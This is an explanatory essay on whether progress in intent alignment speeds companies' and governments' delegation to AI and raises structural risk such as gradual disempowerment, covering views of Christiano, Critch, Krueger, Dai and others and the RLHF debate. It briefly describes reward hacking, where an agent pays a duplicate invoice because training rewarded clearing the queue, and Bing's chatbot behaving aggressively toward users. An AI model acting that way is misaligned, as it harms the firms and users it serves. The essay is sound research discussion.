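# Does Progress on Intent Alignment Speed Delegation to AI and Raise Structural Risk?

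## Intent alignment, delegation and structural risk defined

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. Much AI safety research aims to build such systems, because a powerful system with goals that conflict with people's could do great harm. Some researchers worry that if this work succeeds, companies and governments will have AI they can trust, and may delegate to it sooner the work and decisions that now give ordinary people influence over the economy and the state. People could lose that influence even if no AI system misbehaves. Researchers disagree about whether progress on intent alignment speeds up this delegation and whether the delegation is dangerous.

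Company finance departments already face a small version of the choice. In August 2026 Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, reported on an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) that groups payments into batches. In its first five weeks, the agent ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. One customer spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 of staff time in a week. But the agent does not send the money, and according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system must approve each release.

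Suppose a finance director is considering dropping that last human signature. The average payment is about $8,400, according to Coupa's figures. Sending one such payment to the wrong account, if the firm could not recover it, would cancel about four weeks of the saving the customer reported. The director therefore has good reason to ask how often the agent makes mistakes and how anyone knows. An organisation's deployment threshold is the level of reliability at which it decides to use a system, and much of the dispute is about what happens as AI systems cross that threshold.

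### Alignment, capability, reliability and assurance

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the definition of intent alignment in 2018. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano restated it as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano's model is a human assistant who works as hard as they can for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or know too little to foresee a side effect, and still count as aligned. In one of Christiano's examples, an aligned AI buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user in fact prefers oranges.

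Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and what a person "wants" is even harder to define. Other researchers have used "alignment" more broadly, and some objected that the narrow sense treats urgent problems, such as helping people to understand their own values, as merely matters of competence. The narrow sense is more useful here because the claim in question is that getting AI to do what its operator wants has a bad side effect on society. A definition that already included good results for society would rule out that claim from the start.

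Capability is what a system can do when it tries. A well-aligned payment agent may still pay the same invoice twice because it cannot tell that two scans show one document. A more capable agent might spot the duplicate and pay it anyway, at the same loss to the firm, because its training rewarded it for clearing the queue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this second kind of failure as reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting loopholes in its objective while defeating its designers' purpose.

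Reliability is how consistently a system does the task it was given. It depends on capability and alignment, but neither guarantees it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws its account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides it into four parts. A reliable agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task (consistency), copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools (robustness), indicates fairly accurately when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited damage when it fails (safety, in a narrow sense).

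Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is a poor guide for the finance director. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents each get half of their work right. An erratic agent succeeds half the time on every task, so *p* is always 0.5 and it scores 0. A steady agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and it scores 1. The firm could immediately use the steady agent for the kinds of invoice it always handles correctly, but could do very little with the erratic one.

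Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This weakens the assumption that making models more capable is enough to make them reliable. They did not study value alignment, so the result doesn't show how much alignment research adds.

Assurance is evidence that a system can be trusted, which is different from the system deserving trust. Mastercard has built a tamper-resistant record of what a person authorised an agent to do, and its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, told PYMNTS that trust "must be proven". Assurance costs more for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. Tomašev and colleagues note that in high-stakes work the cost of monitoring and assurance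 can make a human the cheaper choice. People might therefore not delegate to an aligned and reliable agent because nobody can show that it has these qualities.

A buyer sees only the combined result of all this. If the agent's errors fall by half, the cause may be training that made the model better aligned, a more capable model, or a database check that the vendor added. The finance director can't tell which and has little reason to care. This makes the wider dispute harder to settle, because a rise in the use of AI after a rise in reliability does not show that alignment research was responsible.

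### Delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise perform or make. Tomašev and colleagues stress that it transfers authority and responsibility as well as work. By that standard, Coupa's customers have delegated the work of preparing payments but kept the authority to make them. The expense-software company Ramp sells an agent with more authority. It approves an employee's expense by itself if the claim fits company policy and falls below a set amount, and it leaves the 10–15% of transactions that need judgement to human reviewers.

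The stakes probably explain much of the difference. Wrongly approving an airline seat upgrade costs little, but a payment to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible steps call for tighter control. A single organisation can therefore have a separate deployment threshold for each kind of task. In a survey of 1,279 finance decision-makers in early 2026, the research firm Forrester found that AI supported 63% of core finance workflows with simple or pre-configured tasks, but ran only 11% with minimal human input.

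Formal authority is also an imperfect guide to who decides. *Finance teams adopt AI faster than controls, Medius says* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,386 senior finance professionals by the software vendor Medius. Some 90% said that there is always a threshold above which a human must approve an AI decision, yet 45% said that their teams often act on AI recommendations with no human intervention. Both answers can be true if the unchecked recommendations concern small sums, but they suggest that delegation can grow by habit, without anyone deciding to stop requiring human approval.

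### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts tended to sort the dangers of AI into two kinds. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, for instance to make deepfakes for a political smear. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third kind, structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes everyone's environment and incentives.

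Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. On this view, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

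Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest identifying such cases by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal prevents that person's misuse. When the risk is structural, changing one agent's behaviour does little to reduce it. They compare it to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. In the finance example, one firm could keep all its payment clerks out of concern for society. If its competitors cut costs by dismissing theirs, the firm would lose business and there would still be fewer jobs for clerks.

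The three kinds of risk overlap in practice. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. Structural conditions can therefore cause accidents by leading people to deploy unreliable systems. They can also make reliable systems harmful, and the dispute over alignment involves both problems.

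### Gradual disempowerment

The structural risk at the centre of the dispute is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why these systems serve people as well as they do. One is deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is that the systems cannot run without people, which the paper describes as easy to overlook because it has always been true.

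Workers earn wages because firms need their labour, and they spend those wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. The state needs people too. It needs their taxes, which gives it a reason to keep them educated and productive. It needs officials, who apply the law with some discretion. Even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

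AI could remove these needs one by one. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to rentier states, which live on external income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. When a government does not tax its people, they take less part in politics, and it can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might depend on its citizens even less than any oil state has, because it could also automate the army and the civil service.

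No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. The tax software collects the right tax, the surveillance system finds the people it was told to find, and the payment agent pays the right suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". (They use "alignment" in a wider sense than Christiano, for how far any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want.)

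Their argument rests on historical reasoning and analogy. They do not measure how much work AI would have to take over before governments stopped needing their citizens, and they list the search for such tipping points among the open research questions. They also conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment. This is weaker than the claim that progress on intent alignment speeds delegation and raises structural risk, because a measure can fail to prevent a harm without making it more likely.

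### The chain under dispute

To get from "not sufficient" to "makes matters worse", one needs a chain of causes with four links:

1. Alignment work raises the reliability of AI systems.
2. Higher reliability raises the trust that organisations place in them.
3. Greater trust leads organisations to delegate more, or to delegate sooner.
4. More delegation raises structural risk, above all the risk of gradual disempowerment.

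Each link can be weak for its own reasons. If most of an agent's errors come from lack of skill, alignment work does little for its reliability. People may distrust a reliable agent because they lack assurance, or trust an agent more than its reliability warrants. A firm that trusts an agent completely may still have a human sign off because the law or an insurer demands it. How much delegation raises structural risk depends on what people delegate, since automating a government's army would reduce its dependence on its citizens far more than automating a payment run would.

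Even if all four links hold, the chain describes only one way that alignment work affects the world. The same work also reduces accidents, and it may change how dangerous a given amount of delegation is. Judging its overall effect requires comparing the world with the alignment work to the world without it, which means asking what organisations would have deployed instead.

Without the alignment work, the finance director's firm might have kept its clerks, in which case the work led to their losing their jobs. The firm might instead have waited a year or two for more capable models that made fewer errors, in which case the work only made the job losses happen sooner. The timing can still matter, because Kulveit and colleagues expect deployment to outpace the regulators who would have to respond to it. Or the firm might have installed the worse agent at once and accepted its mistakes, because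 $27 is so much less than $2,000. The clerks would then have lost their jobs anyway, and the alignment work would have prevented some errors for the firm and its suppliers.

There are three main views on this comparison. Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Wei Dai have each argued a version of the view that progress on alignment brings delegation forward, because unsolved safety problems would otherwise give leaders a reason to hold back. Others reply that companies and governments would deploy unreliable AI anyway, with worse results. This reply is part of Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Tom Davidson argues for the third view in a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He says the fourth link is mistaken because people who hand decisions to AI that is truly aligned with them can keep their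 influence, since the AI acts on their behalf.

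## The view that alignment progress brings delegation forward

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave an early and detailed account of the worry that alignment research could bring delegation forward before society is ready for it. They reviewed 29 directions for technical research and considered how each might lower or raise the risk of human extinction. They describe people's use of AI as delegation, and sort cases by the number of people and the number of systems. Single/single delegation includes a finance director instructing one payment agent, while multi/multi delegation includes thousands of firms' payment, purchasing and trading agents dealing with one another. Most technical AI safety research at the time dealt with single/single alignment, the alignment of one system with one person or organisation.

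### From one trusted system to many

Critch and Krueger expect single/single delegation to turn into multi/multi delegation soon after it starts to work well. The creators of a powerful system can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what it can do will try to reproduce it. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use it. Society then has many systems whose designers never studied how those systems would interact. As a small precedent, they cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which followed from competing traders' use of automated trading systems.

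Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Knowing how to align one system with one person (single/single alignment) helps researchers who study many people and many systems (multi/multi), and they call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society safely. The harm comes if companies turn the finding into products before multi/multi research has caught up. Solutions to single/single problems, they write, "might increase the willingness of the systems' creators to move forward with deployment", which would make a race between competitors more dangerous. People may also draw the wrong lesson from success with weak systems. They may learn to rely on switching off a faulty machine, which may be politically impossible once the machine runs something like food distribution.

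Their account of the economy anticipates gradual disempowerment. Suppose idealists set up fully automated companies in finance or manufacturing for efficiency, and others later do the same in mining and forestry. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, they would have no reason to trade with people, who would lose the bargaining power that trade gives them. Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, later based much of their argument on this kind of loss.

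Critch and Krueger say they are listing what might happen, not forecasting it. They also cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence for optimism, since governments agreed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that the chemicals it bans damage the ozone layer. A market crash and an environmental treaty are not enough to show how well society would cope with large numbers of aligned AI systems. The claim in ARCHES that alignment makes developers more willing to deploy is a plausible guess about their motives.

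### Research that companies already want

Five months later, Critch (2020) used this worry to advise researchers choosing a field. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored ten established areas by how much they help existential safety, meaning preventing human extinction or a comparable disaster. He also estimated how neglected each area would be in 2030, and called all the scores entirely subjective. Six of the ten areas show the pattern.

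| Research area | What it works on | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding damage on the way to a goal | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 | 4/10 |
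| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | Making AI and its makers answerable | 8/10 | 5/10 |

Preference learning is a part of alignment research, and robustness is close to what a finance director means by reliability. Critch gives them the two lowest scores partly because companies already pay for such work. Advertisers need to model their customers, and technology companies need products that keep working when conditions change. He also thinks the results mostly help companies release products sooner. He makes the same judgement about alignment research as a whole, saying it "hastens the pace at which high-powered AI systems will be rolled out". Governments would then have less time to agree treaties on how to use AI.

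These reasons are in tension. If industry will do the research anyway, one more academic adds little safety but also barely speeds up the roll-out. That fits a score of 1/10, which is low but not negative, better than it supports the claim that alignment progress makes matters worse. The argument that this progress speeds up the roll-out also depends on how firms decide when to release a system. When Christiano questioned it, Critch agreed that he was more or less assuming that firms release a system once it reaches a set level of reliability, so better research mainly brings the release date forward.

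By 2024 Critch was arguing more broadly that advances in AI safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. An obedient model will help a programmer build a more dangerous model if asked. Interpretability tools show developers what is happening inside a system, which speeds up their work. A truthful model gives truthful answers to someone building something unsafe.

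Interpretability was one of Critch's two top-scoring areas in 2020, so he evidently thinks research can speed up development and still be worth doing. He doesn't treat speed as bad in itself. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release helped the public understand what was coming. He also noted that a long delay could let computing hardware accumulate, which would make a later advance more abrupt. He concluded that any technical result can be unsafe depending on who uses it, and that researchers have to think about who will.

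### The ditch of danger

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk to other researchers, Krueger (2023) argued that the worst period might come when alignment is half finished, and called this period the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system does so little useful work that nobody has a reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy or anyone understands how it works. Deploying it can then make a lot of money, and whoever does so keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. Economists call this kind of risk to people outside a transaction an externality.

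Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying for a billion dollars, but with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Krueger hopes he would refuse, but thinks that if such systems exist, humanity will probably not last long, presumably because enough other people would accept.

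A related calculation in Critch's ranking shows how far a firm's deployment threshold can fall below the level society needs. Suppose people perform an AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be a disaster. To be even 55% sure of avoiding disaster, they must be about 99.99994% sure, on average, that each operation is safe. A finance director needs less certainty than that to buy a payment agent, because the firm's own losses from an error are limited.

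The effect of alignment research depends on where AI systems now stand in relation to the ditch. If they are still too unreliable to be useful, progress moves them into it. If companies already sell systems that are useful but only partly trustworthy, as the makers of finance agents do, further progress should move them towards the far side, where they are less likely to fail. On Krueger's own picture, alignment work done today could then reduce the danger.

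Krueger answers that the far side isn't safe. If everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he argues, many people would probably begin to exploit weaknesses in laws and customs that they aren't clever enough to exploit today, and we couldn't expect existing government to cope. AI aligned with each of its users might have a similar effect, which Krueger compares to anarchy, though he allows that society might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. AI aligned only with its developer would concentrate power in one company. In either case, competition would discourage careful oversight, since people may take weeks to discuss a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds.

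### Wei Dai's argument about visible problems

Krueger's argument is about what deployers stand to gain. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, reaches a similar conclusion from what leaders are able to see. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Asked for examples of legible problems, Dai mentioned chatbots that express a wish for human extinction or help terrorists to make biological weapons. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

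1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem.
2. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings deployment forward.
3. Some problems that threaten human survival are illegible, and leaders may well deploy AI without a solution to them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
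5. Work on highly legible problems therefore has "low or even negative expected value" for reducing existential risk.

To take invented dates, suppose researchers solve the legible problems in ten years and the illegible ones in twelve. Leaders deploy AI in year ten, and the world faces the risks from the illegible problems for two years. If extra effort solves the legible problems in year eight, leaders deploy then, and the dangerous period doubles to four years. If the same effort instead solves the illegible problems in year ten, there is no dangerous period.

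The same logic applies to public campaigns. A reply under Dai's post suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has turned to warning the public about AI, relies too heavily on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no remaining reason to hold AI back, even if many other problems were still unsolved.

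Structural risk is a good candidate for an illegible problem, since a test of one payment agent would not detect it. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* proposed gradual disempowerment as an example, and added that work on any alignment problem, legible or not, could help bring it about. Another commenter thought its legibility depends on the audience, since some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* find the danger obvious while others think solving alignment would remove it. Dai explained that the post gives no examples of illegible problems because most readers would misunderstand or dismiss them, which would distract from the general argument.

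Structural risk is hard to fit into Dai's scheme, though. A leader who learns that a chatbot helps terrorists can fix the chatbot or withhold it, but one who understands gradual disempowerment may still deploy, because one firm's restraint would barely change the outcome. Making a structural problem legible to each leader separately might not stop any of them unless they also have a way to act together.

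### Objections and replies

Dai's post drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. One commenter was suspicious of the argument's general form. It holds that a plainly good change will lead other people to do something bad, and concludes that nobody should make the change. The standard retort is that "good things are good", and that reformers should deal with the bad response directly. (The commenter did not fully endorse this retort.)

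Dai had already compared work on legible problems with work on making AI more capable, and a reply in the discussion took the comparison further. It argued that building a more capable model, like solving a legible problem, does harm only if other people respond badly, for example by deploying the model too soon or failing to secure it. Anyone who ignores bad responses when judging safety research should therefore ignore them when judging capabilities research too, which few people who worry about AI would do. The reply shows that researchers have to consider how others will respond to their work, but it doesn't show that the bad responses outweigh the accidents the work prevents.

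Other commenters disputed the first premise, that leaders will hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it. One of them, who called this the "halt assumption", doubted it partly because the Pentagon had given xAI a contract about a week after a scandal over the company's chatbot. Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

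Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy at the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter raised a more specific objection, using the example of Anthropic's model specification, a document that sets out how its AI should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the specification was poor, and argued that without Carlsmith's help it would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

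In the example with invented dates, extra research on the legible problems is harmful under the halt assumption but plainly good without it. Suppose leaders will deploy in year eight whatever happens. Solving the legible problems by then, instead of in year ten, does not change the deployment date. The world faces the illegible risks for four years either way, but the extra research spares it two years of the legible ones.

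Dai replied that one can restate the argument by replacing legible problems with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". This keeps the argument valid but narrows its scope. It now covers a fault that stops customers from buying a payment agent, but not a fault that leaders can see and are willing to tolerate. Only the behaviour of companies and governments can show how many problems fall into each group, and the most direct test is the record of AI developers whose own models have misbehaved.

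Some work on legible problems might slow deployment. A commenter gave the example of research on defending AI systems against attack. If the defences keep failing, the published results give policymakers a reason for caution. This is compatible with Dai's argument, which concerns problems that researchers solve, but people choosing a research project seldom know whether they will succeed.

Dai anticipated a further objection, attributing it to Christiano: researchers may have to solve a legible problem before a less legible one. Aligning today's models, for example, might build the knowledge and skills needed to align much more capable ones. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is and suggested that Christiano consider whether some less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter argued that legibility makes research easier, because people can test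 solutions to a problem once they can demonstrate it in a real system. On this view, the best time to work on a problem may come after it has become obvious.

### Why trusted AI would spread

These arguments are more about what might hold delegation back than about what drives it. Kulveit and colleagues explain much of what drives it by describing the incentives for firms and states to adopt AI.

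They begin their account of firms with competition, predicting that companies which keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage" against those that give AI more control. Training an expert also takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. The law requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but imposes few equivalent duties for AI. Firms may even act on the expectation of automation. If they think AI will soon do the payment clerk's job, they have little reason to train new clerks, and a firm that later wants to return to human staff may find that few people know the work.

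States have similar reasons to delegate, such as military competition and cheaper administration, and another that depends directly on alignment. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases". Such systems also do not take bribes or defy the government on grounds of conscience. A ruler who fears that an automated army might malfunction or turn on the government has a reason to keep human soldiers, who might refuse an order. Reliably obedient AI would remove that reason. This is the closest link in *Gradual Disempowerment* between success at intent alignment and the loss of a check on power.

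The other incentives support the view less than they may seem to. Low cost, easy copying and light regulation would attract firms to any AI that did the job well enough, and a more capable model might do it well enough without new alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues expect that "as AI systems demonstrate their effectiveness, companies will face more pressure to adopt them", but they do not estimate how much of that effectiveness comes from alignment work.

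### What its holders recommend

Based on the argument about legibility, Dai advises researchers to work on illegible problems and, above all, to make them legible to the people who decide on deployment. Dai considers this almost as good as solving the problems, because leaders who understand a problem will delay deployment. The advice therefore depends on the halt assumption as much as the criticism of alignment work does. If leaders deploy despite problems they understand, explaining another one to them will achieve little.

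Critch does not tell researchers to avoid the low-scoring areas. In the comments under the 2020 ranking, he said no one should be afraid of robustness research because it might speed up AI. He thinks only that it contributes little directly to humanity's survival, and he recommends learning about it. His larger proposal is to design AI that fits into society. He says that giving everyone a system aligned with their own wishes amounts to "turning up the volume" on what each person can already do, which may bring a destructive outcome sooner. He would rather build systems that outsiders can inspect and see to be fair and beneficial, so that people have less reason to fight over what the systems are doing.

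Critch also thinks technical research can help governments regulate AI. If the methods needed to comply with a new rule are ten years away, companies can resist the rule by calling it impossible. That argument is harder to make once someone has published a working method. This is why he scores accountability and computational social choice so highly, and it gives researchers a way to contribute that doesn't depend on companies choosing to wait.

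Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how people can keep their influence within a whole society of interacting humans and AI systems. In the meantime, they suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them.

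Krueger goes furthest. He wants more technical work that supports governance, but he also told his audience that humanity may need to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time" and should start preparing now. He compared AI with climate change, on which scientists have agreed for about 40 years without bringing about an adequate response, and said that they did not yet agree at all on the dangers of AI.

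## The view that unreliable AI would be deployed anyway

Krueger's advice to forgo AI for a long time depends on people being able to hold it back. Christiano and several other alignment researchers doubt that leaving AI badly aligned is a good way to do that. They think that without alignment work, companies and governments would delegate to AI almost as soon, and the AI they used would do more damage.

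Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose alignment research brings payment agents into use a year earlier but halves the number of payments they send to the wrong supplier. The claim about timing would then be false and the claim about harm true, and a critic could fairly ask whether fewer errors were worth losing a year of preparation. Or suppose the agents would have arrived on the same date without the research, and the vendors' ordinary database checks would have caught the same errors. The claim about timing would then be true, but the claim about harm would be false because the research prevented no additional errors.

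### How RLHF works

The most detailed argument about timing concerns RLHF, which Christiano helped to develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Language models of that period were trained to continue text from the internet, so they often extended an instruction instead of following it. In one test, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was given a prompt to write a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories.

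Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to correct this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step alone is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
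3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers scored higher.

They called the result InstructGPT. It answered the French prompt by starting the story. Contractors preferred the full-size version's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

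This is good evidence that alignment work can make a system more reliable. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models. Both sides of the later dispute could use that conclusion, since it suggests that alignment research helped to sell AI and that companies had a commercial reason to do the research themselves.

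### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. Two months later, Christiano, who had left the company in 2021, responded to critics who thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

Christiano first argued that somebody else would almost certainly have built RLHF by the time it mattered much to companies' profits. It did not matter much yet, in Christiano's view, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. Christiano also expected safety researchers to add little to capabilities by accident, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

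Another argument was that holding back creates an "overhang", a gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. Progress slows for a while, then speeds up abruptly when people discover their mistake. Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. He preferred a world where training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because low spending now leaves room for a sudden rise later. This matters for structural risk because institutions find it harder to adapt when change is abrupt. Krueger also allowed that society might cope with aligned AI if the change were smooth enough.

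Christiano also compared making AI worse at what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code. A badly designed tax code makes paying taxes more painful, so the public may resist new ones. That might keep taxes low, but each tax people do pay does more harm to society. Christiano conceded that the tactic might suit someone whose goal was simply lower taxes. The analogy is therefore a good reply to someone who worries about accidents but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who see delegation itself as dangerous and so have a reason to want less of it even if each delegated task does more harm.

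Some critics worried, much as Dai did, that RLHF hides problems and lets developers avoid deeper fixes. Christiano replied that developers who ran into such a problem without RLHF would adopt it then or find another superficial fix. He thought the critics were too optimistic about how much superficial faults push people to find deep solutions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the claim about profits hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. He said RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that it had removed a commercial bottleneck by giving developers finer control over the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, which was that they said controversial things. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He estimated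 that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano answered that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3, trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. In his view, the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

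Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence of how well supervised training could substitute for RLHF. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version that had gone through only the supervised step about 73% of the time. They could evidently tell the difference, but a win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were. A participant in the discussion suspected that RLHF did little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones, and pointed out that fear of bad answers largely decides whether a company releases a product.

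A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users, which provided a rough test. Habryka relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the substitute for RLHF did not produce a viable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so they couldn't use the case to settle the argument.

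Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than their language suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks and gave RLHF at least half the credit, which would be at least one to two months. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including some on training early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

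### Conjecture's objection

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in February 2023, disputes the claim that someone else would have done the work anyway. Conjecture argues that markets find every profitable idea only when many informed people are looking, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and they felt little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and laboratories began training models to use it once it was public. Because such delays slow progress, Conjecture also rejects the argument about overhangs, saying that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner.

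Conjecture makes two further points about small accelerations. The first is that a small early gain has large effects later when progress is exponential. This is only partly right, because the gap in capability grows but the date on which AI reaches a given level moves by a fixed amount. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days. The shift would be larger if the early gain also attracted investment and so raised the rate of growth, as Habryka thinks ChatGPT did.

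Every alignment researcher could excuse their own contribution as small, but the contributions add up. On the same assumptions, a hundred separate gains of 1% would bring each milestone forward by about 17 months, which is long enough to matter to a government drafting a law. Christiano could therefore be right that his own work speeds things up by only a few days, while the field as a whole speeds them up considerably.

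Replaceability also reduces the benefits of the work, because if somebody else would have built RLHF, they would have made chatbots more truthful too. Christiano answers that doing the work early let researchers move on sooner to harder problems. But he admitted that the more ambitious methods he had planned next needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He found this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

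The RLHF episode counts against the claim that alignment work has no effect on timing. Even Christiano concedes a speedup of a few days, though neither side could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not used RLHF. The episode is weaker evidence about delegation. The participants estimated effects on investment and the arrival of AGI, but nobody tried to estimate how much authority companies had handed to AI because of RLHF. Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean handing it authority, since a person who asks for a summary still decides what to do with it.

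### How much safety research adds to capability

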